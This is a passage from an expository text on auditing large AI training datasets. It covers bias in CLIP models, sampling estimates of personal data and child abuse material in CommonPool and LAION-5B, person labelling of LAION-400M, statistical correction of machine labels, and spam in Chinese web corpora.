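Other researchers have used models as the units in their sample. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models on 1,004 synthetic faces that people had rated for 34 attributes, from age to trustworthiness. They measured how closely each model's judgements matched the human ratings, including the prejudices in those ratings. To study the effect of dataset size, they compared groups of nine models.

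Increasing the training data from 80 million pairs to 400 million brought the models significantly closer to human judgements on 17 of the 34 attributes. A further increase to 2.32 billion made no significant difference for most attributes. The exceptions included trustworthiness and sexuality, which nobody can see in a face. One or two false positives are likely in 34 tests, so the 17 results are much more reliable than the few exceptions.

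Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) expanded the comparison to 131 models and 26 datasets in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. Their tests measure whether a model places one group closer than another to pleasant words and pictures. Dataset choice predicted bias best, and model design mattered little. Datasets that developers had filtered to improve accuracy tended to produce more bias. Ghate and colleagues also cite an earlier study of nine CLIP models in which those trained on larger datasets showed less gender bias, the opposite of what Birhane and colleagues found for ViT-L/14.

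The largest of these studies also links more data to less bias, though it defines bias differently. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models for reliance on misleading cues, such as using a person's gender to guess their hair colour. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. Models with larger training datasets tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.57 on the hair-colour test and 0.41 on a harder test with cars pasted onto misleading backgrounds. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by dataset size and by score gives the same order.) Model size had almost no correlation with the score on the harder test (0.05).

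Sarridis and colleagues found that filtered datasets helped reduce bias, but Ghate and colleagues found that filtering for accuracy was associated with more bias. Both findings can be right because a model may stop guessing hair colour from gender and still link some groups with unpleasant words.

Models trained on the same data share its quirks, so 194 models trained on only 24 datasets are a smaller sample than they appear for a question about datasets. Wolfe and colleagues had nine models for each dataset size but only one dataset of each size, so they too can't fully separate the effect of the number of pairs from the effect of how LAION chose them.

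A better-controlled experiment would draw random subsets of different sizes from one dataset and train several models on each, with the same batch size and number of pictures processed. Such an experiment with ten ViT-L/14 models trained like the LAION team's would take about 350,000 GPU-hours, while Al Sahili and colleagues ran their full set of tests on one processor in under half an hour.

Auditors without that much computing power depend on models others have trained, but they could still improve on the 2023 comparison. The models Wolfe and colleagues used include 29 that other researchers had trained to study the effects of scale. Running the same 597 photographs through all of them, with several sets of labels, would take very little computing and no new training.

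## CommonPool and LAION-5B: looking for rare and illegal content

Estimating how much of something a dataset contains is a different task from finding every instance of it, and the people who checked CommonPool and LAION-5B faced both. A random sample can show roughly how many résumés a dataset contains, but it is little help to someone who wants their own résumé removed, because a 0.1% sample has only a one in a thousand chance of including that image.

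### From 3,770 keyword matches to 168 résumés

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues searched CommonPool for personal information. They used its smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million of the 12.8 billion image-text pairs. When they downloaded the images in April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, which left about 10 million pairs.

Software that reads text in pictures found terms such as "resume" or "cover letter" in 3,770 of them. The researchers could inspect 3,634 of these, and 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously made up. They then looked for each person online and counted a document only if a LinkedIn profile or news article with the same name also matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city or graduation year.

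| Stage | In the 0.1% sample | Multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matches | 3,770 | 3.8 million |
| Legible and apparently genuine | 805 | 805,000 |
| Tied to a person with a public online presence | 168 | 168,000 |

The keyword search alone matched nearly four million items, most of which were not résumés. Of the 168 résumés that remained, 112 gave a physical address, and some included government identification numbers or the birth dates of the person's children.

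Hong and colleagues put the total for all of CommonPool at between 136,000 and 200,000. For something this rare, the sampling error is easy to work out. The number of items found varies from one random draw to the next with a standard deviation of

√( n·p(1 − p) ) ≈ √( n·p )

because 1 − p is almost exactly 1. The best estimate of n·p is the number found, so the standard deviation is about √168, or 13. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the 95% interval is 143 to 193 résumés in the sample, or 143,000 to 193,000 in the whole.

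The published range is wider because Hong and colleagues give intervals for three estimates and apply the Bonferroni correction described above for comparing many groups of faces. The correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.39, which gives a range of 137,000 to 199,000, almost exactly the one they published.

The margin of error depends on how many résumés were found, and 168 is enough for an estimate within about 15%. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would probably have contained no résumés, since the expected number is 0.13.

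### Why the true number is probably higher

The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for résumés in the sample that went uncounted, and there were probably many. Hong and colleagues excluded 637 apparently genuine documents because they couldn't match them to anyone online, but they note that some of those people may have private profiles or none. If all 637 were genuine, the estimate would be 805,000.

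The search also missed documents in its first step. The text-reading software, the best of the four programs compared, recognised 68% of the words in a test on 100 pictures. The keywords were mostly English. A separate search of the captions produced about 14,000 more candidates, too many to inspect by hand. The software also couldn't read pictures whose links had died, although people who downloaded CommonPool in 2023 would have received them.

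All these errors lower the count. People inspected the pictures the software flagged and removed the false alarms, but nobody inspected the millions it hadn't flagged. Hong and colleagues therefore call the result a lower bound and quote "at least 136,000", the bottom of the interval.

### A hundred million unblurred faces

CommonPool's download software blurs the faces that its makers' detector found. To estimate how many faces that detector had missed, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random pictures. Amazon's detector found at least one face in 1,445 pictures where CommonPool's had found none. The researchers checked all 1,445 and found 854 with real human faces, 357 with drawings or cartoons and 234 false alarms.

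The rate is therefore 854 in 100,000, and applying it to 12.8 billion pairs gives 109 million pictures. With the same correction as before, the interval is 100 to 119 million. Although the sample was less than a thousandth of one percent of CommonPool, the estimate is accurate to within about 9%.

This figure is also a lower bound. It leaves out faces that both detectors missed, and pictures in which CommonPool's detector found one face but overlooked another. But most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), so many of these people would be hard to recognise. A name appeared with 52 of the 854 pictures, though, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13, which scales up to about 6 million pictures.

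### When one item is enough

Hong and colleagues also found passports, driving licences, Social Security numbers, and credit cards with their security codes, but didn't estimate totals for these. One confirmed passport proves that CommonPool contains passports, and a larger sample wouldn't make that more certain.

In privacy law, a single item can matter however rare such items are, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no minimum number of people. According to Hong and colleagues, an organisation within its reach can have obligations because it holds data about one person in the EU, even if the data was already public. If that person asks the organisation to delete a photograph, it has to search for that photograph, and a total count, such as the dataset's roughly 168,000 résumés, doesn't show where any individual item is.

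Totals still matter for some legal questions. Oregon's privacy law generally applies to organisations that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents in a year, and California's law uses a similar threshold as one of several tests. The GDPR requires a formal risk assessment for some large-scale processing. An estimate from a sample could help show that a company has reached one of these thresholds.

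### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose an auditor checks a random sample for passports and finds none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none among n items is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The auditor wants the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. The usual choice is the rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and p ≈ 3/n

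This formula, which statisticians call the rule of three, also gave the earlier limit for East Asian faces in OpenAI's test. For 12.8 million pairs, the limit is about one passport in 4.3 million pairs. At that rate, 12.8 billion pairs would contain about 3,000 passports.

If a dataset contains K passports and the auditor examines a share f of it, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − f)^K, regardless of the dataset's size.

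| Share of the dataset examined, with nothing found | Number that could still be in the whole dataset |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 50% | 4 |

The auditor would have to examine 95% of the dataset to rule out even one passport with 95% confidence. The sampling fraction therefore matters a great deal for estimating how many individual items the audit may have missed, although it hardly affects how precisely a sample measures a rate.

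The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every passport in the sample. If the software catches only half of them, the full dataset could contain about 6,000 passports even when the software finds none in a 0.1% sample.

### The 2021 warning about LAION-400M

Within weeks of the release of LAION-400M, LAION's first large dataset, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe found pornography in it, including scenes of rape. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), they report that a public search page for the dataset returned such images even for innocent words like "aunty".

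A search page shows only the top-ranked results, so the three researchers also downloaded the text files and searched all 413.9 million captions. The word "Desi", which refers to South Asian people and culture, appeared in 34,516 of them. In 34.1% of those image-caption pairs, the caption or web address also contained one of seven terms such as "porn", "sex" or "hot". LAION had tagged 79% of these pairs as unlikely to be unsafe.

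This was a full pass, which needed little computing because it only compared strings of letters. It had no sampling error, but the label error could be large. The paper describes the method as a simple string match. If that included matches inside longer words, "hot" would have matched every "photo" and "hotel", and the 34.1% would be far too high.

The search pages alone showed that LAION's filters had let violent pornography through, but they couldn't show whether the dataset contained illegal images of children. The following year, LAION published LAION-5B, which is 14 times larger.

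### The search for illegal images in LAION-5B

In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology, began to look for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Someone outside the group had sent in a batch of suspicious entries. The team kept looking even though none of the entries matched a known illegal image, as Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

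Searching for or viewing child sexual abuse images is a crime in the United States, so Thiel's team couldn't draw a sample and examine it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), they used fingerprints, which are short codes computed from image files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the fingerprints of known abuse images, and software can compare a dataset with those lists without showing anyone a picture. The team also used other automated methods to find images that might not be on the lists.

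The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view the material, checked the results. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports a final count of 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. Some pictures appeared more than once. LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report.

The team had examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about 0.5% of LAION-5B, but the sample wasn't random, because the team concentrated on pictures that LAION's classifier had flagged as unsafe. Scaling up the results as if it were random would give a total of about 184,000 illegal images, which is almost certainly far too high.

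Thiel's report calls its count a significant undercount. The fingerprint lists are incomplete, the classifiers make mistakes, and about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the team had found, and described this as a gut feeling. If that estimate is based on the 1,008 validated entries, the range is roughly 2,000 to 5,000.

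LAION had checked every entry before release and tried to remove illegal images, as part of its filtering with CLIP. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had conceded in a public chat quoted by 404 Media that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". Thiel argued that LAION could have removed all the known images if it had worked with a child-safety organisation while assembling the dataset.

### Re-LAION-5B

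LAION compared the whole of LAION-5B with lists from three partners, then released Re-LAION-5B, a revised dataset of about 5.5 billion pairs, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024).

| Source of the list | Fingerprints on the list | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
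| All lists, counting each link once | – | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. Its staff didn't open them or look at the pictures. They also removed tens of millions of other links that their filters had flagged, partly so that the list of removals wouldn't point to the illegal material. Human Rights Watch had also reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION removed the ones it could match, although it judged many harmless.

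LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to such material known to its partners, and on that basis rejects claims of many thousands. It reasons that many of the links must be dead because organisations work to get known images taken offline. It estimates that 1,228 are dead by subtracting the 1,008 live links that Stanford found. But Stanford had examined only part of the dataset, so some of the 1,228 may have been live links that its team never checked. Links that were dead by 2024 may also have worked when developers downloaded the images to train their models.

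The figure of 2,236 is better understood as a minimum than as a full count of the illegal images in LAION-5B. In an earlier paper on CommonPool's filtering, Hong and colleagues make the general point that a search without matches rules out only images already on the lists. Individual lists also missed links that others caught. The Canadian list, for example, had 14 million fingerprints but matched only half of the 2,236 links.

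The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many links none of them matched. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. The Canadian and British lists together matched about 1,140 links. Stanford's matched 1,714, and the totals imply that about 615 of these were also on the other lists. So the Canadian and British lists matched about 36% of Stanford's links. If they matched the same share of all such links, the total would be about 3,200.

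That figure could be too high or too low. Stanford had sent its findings to the Canadian Centre, which probably increased the overlap and lowered the estimate. Some of Stanford's fingerprints may also belong to suspected images that no one confirmed. Still, 3,200 is compatible with Thiel's guess and suggests that LAION dismissed the higher estimates too confidently.

### What random samples would have found

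These 2,236 links make up about one in 2.6 million of the 5.85 billion in LAION-5B. The table shows what an auditor could have expected to find in random samples of the dataset, assuming the auditor could recognise every such image.

| Number in the dataset | Expected in a sample of 10,000 | Expected in a 0.1% sample (5.85 million) | Chance that the 0.1% sample has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 (validated by outside organisations) | 0.002 | 1.0 | 36% |
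| 2,236 (matched and removed) | 0.004 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 5,040 (five times the validated number) | 0.009 | 5.0 | 0.6% |

A sample of 10,000 pairs would almost certainly have contained no illegal images, as in the earlier example of one illegal image per million pairs. The 0.1% sample would probably have revealed the problem, but the estimate of its scale would have been poor. Two matches would have given a 95% interval from about 240 to 7,200 matches in the full dataset.

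Stanford validated 1,008 links through its targeted search, whereas a random sample of 32 million entries would contain about 12 of the 2,236 links. However, Stanford's result can't be extrapolated to the whole dataset. An auditor who wants both a productive search and an estimate for the whole dataset could search the likeliest part thoroughly and sample the rest at random, but for material this rare the random sample would have to be enormous.

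### What a full pass can miss

Removing the illegal links required checking the whole dataset, but this took little computing. LAION had calculated fingerprints for all the pictures in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it only had to compare those fingerprints with the partners' lists. An outsider would first have had to download billions of pictures, risking a crime by doing so.

Fingerprints work only for known images. Finding new ones requires a classifier, which makes mistakes. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) gives an idea of how many by testing software on a simpler task, finding ordinary photographs of children so that developers can leave them out of the training data. On LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million pictures, the chosen method took nine days on eight A100 processors and detected 87.3% of the pictures with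 children. The roughly 519,000 it missed would have stayed in the dataset. If 7% of the pictures in LAION-2B-en show children and the software misses the same share, about 21 million would remain.

The researchers could measure that miss rate with a small hand-labelled sample because children appear in about 12% of the pictures in LAION-Face. Illegal images are much rarer, so auditors would learn very little about them from the same kind of check. If an organisation allowed to view such material looked at 10,000 random pictures from Re-LAION-5B and found no abuse, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 1.7 million illegal images in the dataset. LAION therefore limits its claim to links that its partners knew about in July 2024.

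## LAION-400M: labelling every person in the dataset

University researchers have also run models over every available picture in a large dataset. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (October 2025), a team from Munich, Paris and Berkeley tried to find every person in LAION-400M and label each one's apparent gender and race. The team's copy, from September 2022, held 375.7 million pairs, 90.7% of the original, because the other pictures were no longer online.

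A random sample of a few thousand people would have been enough to estimate the shares of men and women. But the team also compared more than 2,000 words, many of them rare, with the biases of models trained on such data, and a sample that small would have ruined that comparison.

### From pictures to 200 million labelled people

The team first ran YOLO11, a detector that draws a box around each person in a picture. They set it to keep doubtful detections, since they could discard false ones later but couldn't recover people it had missed. It found 98% of the people marked in one test collection and 95% in another.

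The main text gives 276,824,258 boxes, but an appendix gives 267,434,822, and neither explains the 9.4 million difference. The description of the released files repeats the larger figure, so the smaller one may come from an earlier run. For the gender and race results, the researchers dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million pictures. They chose that limit by shrinking 1,286 photographs until software matched people's judgements of gender less than 90% of the time.

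They then had large models label a sample of boxes and trained small classifiers to imitate the large models, much as developers of text datasets do. For gender, three vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, each labelled 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. All three agreed on about 2.2 million. The training and test data came from 100,000 boxes, split equally among the four labels, and the three models had agreed on nearly all of them. The classifier was right on 97.2% of 10,000 test boxes.

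Labelling race took an extra step. The researchers searched the captions for country names and related words, and took a million boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it to the group that the search word suggested. About a third of the candidates for "Black" passed, but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The race classifier scored 87.3% on its test boxes.

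Both scores probably overstate how well the classifiers perform, because the models had agreed on most of the test boxes. They disagreed on more than a quarter of the gender sample, and those boxes are presumably harder to classify. Tested against human labels, the gender classifier scored 95% on one collection and 90% on another, though the researchers suspect errors in the second collection's labels.

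Models that agree can also all be wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three language models label 280 tweets about abortion. According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but the models labelled 27.9%, 43.9% and 43.9% as opposed.

Finally, the LAION-400M team ran both classifiers on all 199.9 million boxes and had a model with 8 billion parameters write a paragraph about each person. The acknowledgements list the computing centres but not the hours used. Each classifier would have needed about 180 GPU-hours if it ran at the speed of the LAION team's pass over LAION-5B. It probably needed less, because its network is smaller than the one used in that pass. The written descriptions must have taken far more GPU-hours.

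### Who is in the pictures

The classifier labelled 42% of the people male and 35% female. It labelled the race of more than half of them "unclear". It labelled about 28% White, roughly four times the share it labelled Black, the next largest group. The true White share is probably higher, because in tests the classifier wrongly labelled White people "unclear" more often than people from other groups.

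The classifier's mistakes could easily shift any of these shares by more than a percentage point.

The researchers also checked the full dataset for hateful captions, using the same hate-speech classifier as Birhane and colleagues. The results agreed with those from the earlier sample of 3.2 million captions, which is further evidence that the sample was large enough, but both audits share any errors the classifier makes. Using the new gender labels, the researchers found a higher rate of hateful captions for pictures of women than for pictures of men. They note that many high scores came from sexual content.

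To see whether their findings held for another dataset, they ran the same detector and classifiers on CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs from the web. It had a similar mix of people, with somewhat more labelled White.

### People in captions about crime

The researchers collected every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" or "arrest". They compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the dataset overall, leaving out pictures with unclear or mixed labels.

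| Group | Change from its usual share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People labelled Middle Eastern therefore appeared about three times as often as expected. Their captions were also the most negative in tone. Excluding neutral captions, 40% were negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

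These captions aren't necessarily accusations against the person in the picture. A report of an arrest may include a photograph of a police officer, and "assassin", another word on the list, appears in the titles of films and video games.

The race classifier may also make different mistakes in crime-related pictures than elsewhere. If it has learned to associate military clothing with the Middle East, for example, it will label too many people as Middle Eastern in reports of conflict. If a group makes up 3% of the people with a race label, a rise of 206% takes it to 9.2%. For label error alone to produce that rise, the classifier would have to wrongly assign the group's label to an extra 6 of every 100 other people in the crime-related pictures. A rise of 13% takes the group to 3.4%, which would require only an extra 4 mistakes per 1,000. Label error therefore probably doesn't explain the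 largest result, but it could explain the smallest ones.

The written descriptions showed similar associations. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that pick out recurring patterns, to find the topics most typical of each combination of race and gender. These included Islam, firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, and ice hockey, ageing and management for White men. Because a model wrote the descriptions, some associations may come from that model rather than the pictures.

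### How well the data predict a model's bias

The researchers next tested whether gender bias in the data predicts gender bias in models. They used lists of words for occupations, social roles and personal qualities, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

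They measured CLIP's bias for each word c with the score

d(c) = [ mean of cos(x, c) over F − mean of cos(y, c) over M ] / s

F is a set of pictures of women and M is a set of pictures of men. The cosines are CLIP similarity scores between each picture and the word, and s is their standard deviation over both sets. A positive score means that CLIP places the word closer to the pictures of women. For Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, the researchers aimed for 100 usable pictures per word and calculated the share that showed women.

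A linear fit then predicted each model's bias from the share of women in the data. For CLIP, the fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in bias between words, depending on the pictures used for F and M. The fit was closest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on parts of LAION-5B, the figures were 64% and 63%. The paper summarises these results as the data explaining 60% to 70% of gender bias.

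That percentage describes differences between words, not a model's overall lean. If training moved every word equally far towards men, the line would fit just as well. Both models show signs of such a shift. In CLIP, words that appear about equally often with men and women tend to lean male. For many words, Stable Diffusion mostly draws men even though the pictures in the data mostly show women. The fit was poor for 59 crime words and 42 personality traits.

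A good fit doesn't prove that the captions caused the bias, because words with different shares of women may also differ in their other associations. A developer could test this more directly by changing the gender balance in the data and retraining the model.

### What a 1% sample would have lost

The researchers used only words that appeared in at least 100 LAION-400M captions, which left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from another. A 1% sample would contain about one caption for each of the rarest words. Applying the same 100-caption minimum to that sample would exclude most words with fewer than 10,000 captions in the full dataset.

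Using the rare words anyway would make the data look like a worse predictor than they are. If a word has n usable pictures, sampling error adds noise to its measured share of women, and the line then explains less of the variation:

R²(observed) ≈ R²(true) × V / (V + e/n)

R² is the share of variation the line accounts for, V is the variance of the true shares across words, and e/n is the average sampling variance. Suppose the true shares average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so V is 0.04 and e is 0.21. Suppose also that exact shares would give an R² of 0.65.

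| Usable pictures for each word | Expected R² |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

An auditor with one picture per word could wrongly conclude that the data had little to do with the model's bias. Even in the full audit, the rarest words may have had far fewer than 100 usable pictures, because the researchers seem to have applied the minimum to captions before removing pictures that showed nobody or both sexes.

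But the comparison didn't require labelling everyone. A team could have searched all the captions for each of the comparison's 2,617 words, then labelled the people in up to 5,000 pictures per word. That would be at most 13 million pictures, or 3.5% of the dataset.

The main advantage of labelling everyone is that researchers can use the labels to answer new questions later. They can look up a new word without running the classifiers again, or select a balanced subset for training. The team releases the boxes and descriptions publicly, but provides the gender and race labels only on request.

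### What the full dataset couldn't supply

The researchers tried the same comparison for race, but the results were inconclusive because too few pictures of people who weren't White had captions containing the words being studied. If the pictures captioned with a rare word show 100 people in the same racial proportions as the whole dataset, only about seven will have the label "Black", and the smaller groups may have one or two people each. The audit had already used every example available. The researchers suggest experiments with rebalanced data instead.

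Labelling every person also couldn't establish which labels were correct. When people checked the race labels on 648 images, their agreement with the classifier was 0.638, where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.654. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagreed.

Even if those images were spread evenly over the seven groups and "unclear", each label would have only 81. An error rate for one label could then be off by as much as 11 percentage points, which is too imprecise to use to correct the counts.

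### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

Auditors can combine machine labels for every item with human labels for a random sample. Statisticians have long used this approach under the name two-phase sampling. Prediction-powered inference, a newer name, applies it to the predictions of AI models. To estimate the share of items with some property, an auditor calculates

estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

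For each item, f is 1 if the machine finds the property and 0 if it doesn't, and y records a person's answer in the same way. The first part of the formula is the machine's estimate from all N items in the dataset, and the second is its average error in the sample of n items that a person has checked.

Suppose the gender classifier labels 35% of all boxes female, and people check 2,000 random boxes. They find a woman in 70 boxes that the classifier hadn't labelled female, and no woman in 40 that it had. The correction is (70 − 40) / 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 36.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.0 point. Without the classifier, the same 2,000 human labels would give a margin of 2.1 points, and people would need to label about 8,500 boxes to match the combined estimate's margin.

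This method needs no error rates from another dataset, unlike the correction from known error rates used earlier for hateful captions. It also works when the machine's mistakes fall mainly on certain kinds of item. However, it requires a random sample and reliable human labels. If people can't tell what a picture shows, their uncertainty carries over into the estimate.

The human sample is necessary even when a machine's total has been correct before. Kotte had a model called Zephyr label 500 tweets, of which 43.0% were hateful according to the reference labels. Zephyr also labelled 43.0% as hateful, but only because its mistakes cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. In a dataset where only 10% of tweets were hateful, the same error rates would give an estimate of 28%.

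### Why missed cases are hard to find

Many validation checks cover only the items a machine has flagged, so they cannot find the items it missed. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. About 95% of the postings it flagged as remote were remote, so a check of those alone would have found few errors. But the model missed 2,637 (55%) of the 4,787 postings that employers had marked remote.

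The missed jobs tended to have longer postings, which mentioned remote work only once, in the middle or near the end. They also paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs the model had found, so the machine labels gave a pay difference of about 9% between remote and other jobs, compared with about 15% after correction. Farahat used the employers' records to remove the false alarms, but the estimate stayed too low. Adding the missed jobs eliminated the error.

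A simple random sample is a poor way to find such cases. About 13% of the postings were remote and the model missed 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 postings would contain about 18 misses. Farahat's analysis divided the postings into ten groups, so each group would have fewer than two misses on average.

The problem is much worse when the property is rare, as with hateful captions. In the earlier sample from LAION-400M, the classifier flagged 0.298% of captions. Suppose an auditor draws separate random samples of flagged and unflagged captions, and people reading them find the following numbers of hateful captions.

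| | Captions in the dataset | Captions read | Hateful | Contribution to the estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.23 million | 1,000 | 400 | 0.119% | ±0.009 points |
| Unflagged | 411.8 million | 9,000 | 9 | 0.100% | ±0.065 points |
| Together | 413 million | 10,000 | 409 | 0.219% | ±0.066 points |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the nine hateful captions that the classifier missed. Each represents almost 46,000 captions in the dataset, so one more or one fewer would noticeably change the estimate.

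Drawing the two samples separately still helps. With a simple random sample of 10,000, human labels alone would give a margin of 0.09 points. Applying the correction formula to that sample would widen the margin slightly, to 0.10, because the classifier's mistakes outnumber the hateful captions in this example.

Farahat recommends starting with a pilot of 150 to 300 items that covers both flagged and unflagged ones in every group, and using the results to plan a larger second round. The usual rule for dividing the work, called Neyman allocation, is

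n(s) ∝ N(s) × S(s)

The number of readings for each group s is proportional to N(s) × S(s), where N(s) is the group's size and S(s) is the spread of the machine's errors within it. If a pilot found no errors in a large group, this formula would assign it no readings. To prevent this, Farahat uses the rule of three to set a minimum for S(s).

The classifier's scores can show where its misses are likely to be. Suppose the 1% of captions that score just below the threshold for a flag contain 80% of the hateful captions the classifier missed. An auditor who can read 10,000 captions would then read about 800 flagged captions, 1,500 from just below the threshold and 7,700 from the rest. The margin would fall from 0.066 points to 0.036. Without the extra group, the auditor would have to read about 33,000 captions to get the same precision.

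Running the classifier on more captions wouldn't narrow this margin. Farahat shows more generally that, for a fixed human-labelled sample, labelling more items by machine can't reduce the uncertainty below a certain level.

The people checking the labels shouldn't see the outcome the audit is studying. In the LinkedIn study, a reader who could see salaries seemed more inclined to call well-paid jobs remote, though the evidence wasn't conclusive. To check the race results for crime-related captions in LAION-400M, an auditor could sample extra images with those captions and show the checkers only the cropped pictures.

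## Web text corpora: sampled, complete and agent-run audits

Developers train language models on far more web text than anyone could read. Common Crawl alone holds about a petabyte (a thousand terabytes). Auditors have used samples to estimate what such text contains, run programs over every document, and let a language-model agent choose what to read. A sample can show how common spam is, but it misses nearly all duplicates.

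### Estimating spam in Chinese text from a 0.25% sample

After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, researchers noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from pornography, gambling and scam sites. Developers build a vocabulary with software that looks for frequent strings, so these tokens suggested that the underlying text was full of spam. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into an audit method in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*.

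Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with small units of text, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into one token, and repeats this many times. A phrase repeated word for word on thousands of pages, such as the Chinese for "watch online", becomes a single token. Auditors can therefore find new spam phrases without a list of banned words.

Zhang and colleagues build a BPE vocabulary from a small part of a corpus and count how often each token occurs. They then search the web for each token, and a language model uses the results to label it normal, adult, gambling, gaming, video or anomalous (mostly meaningless fragments). *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) provides the categories and the expert labels used to train this model. The search helps because spam can look harmless. For example, one gambling brand's name is the Chinese for "Philippines" followed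 by a phrase that can mean "apply for a PhD". Finally, they add up the counts in each category and classify every category except "normal" as pollution.

A test of the method compared samples with a much larger reference text. With a 0.25% sample, the analysis ran 148 times faster and used about a thirty-sixth of the memory. The category shares had a relative error of 4.25%, so a category that made up 20% of the reference would typically be off by less than one percentage point. But the sample recovered only 77% of the reference's tokens, and a 0.10% sample recovered 70%. The category error rose to about 5% in the smallest samples. These error figures are only approximate, because a separate test in the same paper found an error of 2.6% at 0.10%.

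The category shares hold up better than the list of tokens because frequent tokens dominate the shares, and the missing tokens are mostly rare.

To save time, the software takes these samples by reading a continuous stretch from the start of the data instead of sampling at random. On the Common Crawl text used for testing, this took 77 seconds instead of 29 minutes and was about as accurate as random sampling. That text was evidently well mixed, as LAION's files were, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison for the other corpora they audited.

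### From 83% in OSCAR to 0.5% in WuDao

The audit covered 11 open Chinese corpora, including these six.

| Corpus | Share of corpus sampled | Polluted tokens | Largest type of pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 1.53% | 83.38% | Adult, 76.10% |
| mC4 | 14.00% | 25.41% | Gambling, 23.17% |
| HPLT | 0.19% | 4.95% | Adult, 1.95% |
| CulturaX | 0.94% | 3.36% | Gambling, 2.45% |
| ChineseWebText | 0.76% | 2.35% | Anomalous, 1.73% |
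| WuDao | 1.34% | 0.50% | Anomalous, 0.31% |

The percentages count only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. Most Chinese words have one or two, so ordinary prose produces few such tokens and copied slogans produce many. The 83% figure for OSCAR therefore describes these longer tokens, not the share of its documents that are spam. Comparing the corpora is more informative. CulturaX combines releases of mC4 and OSCAR, but its makers cleaned the text heavily, and its rate is far lower than that of either source.

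Label error matters much more for the clean corpora. The model mislabelled 2.68% of the tokens in a test, so Zhang and colleagues changed that share of labels at random and recalculated the pollution in six yearly Common Crawl snapshots. The totals, which ranged from 35% to 80%, changed by at most 1.55 percentage points. The published changes match those expected if each altered label were equally likely to become any of the other five. By the same calculation, WuDao's rate would rise from 0.5% to about 3.2%.

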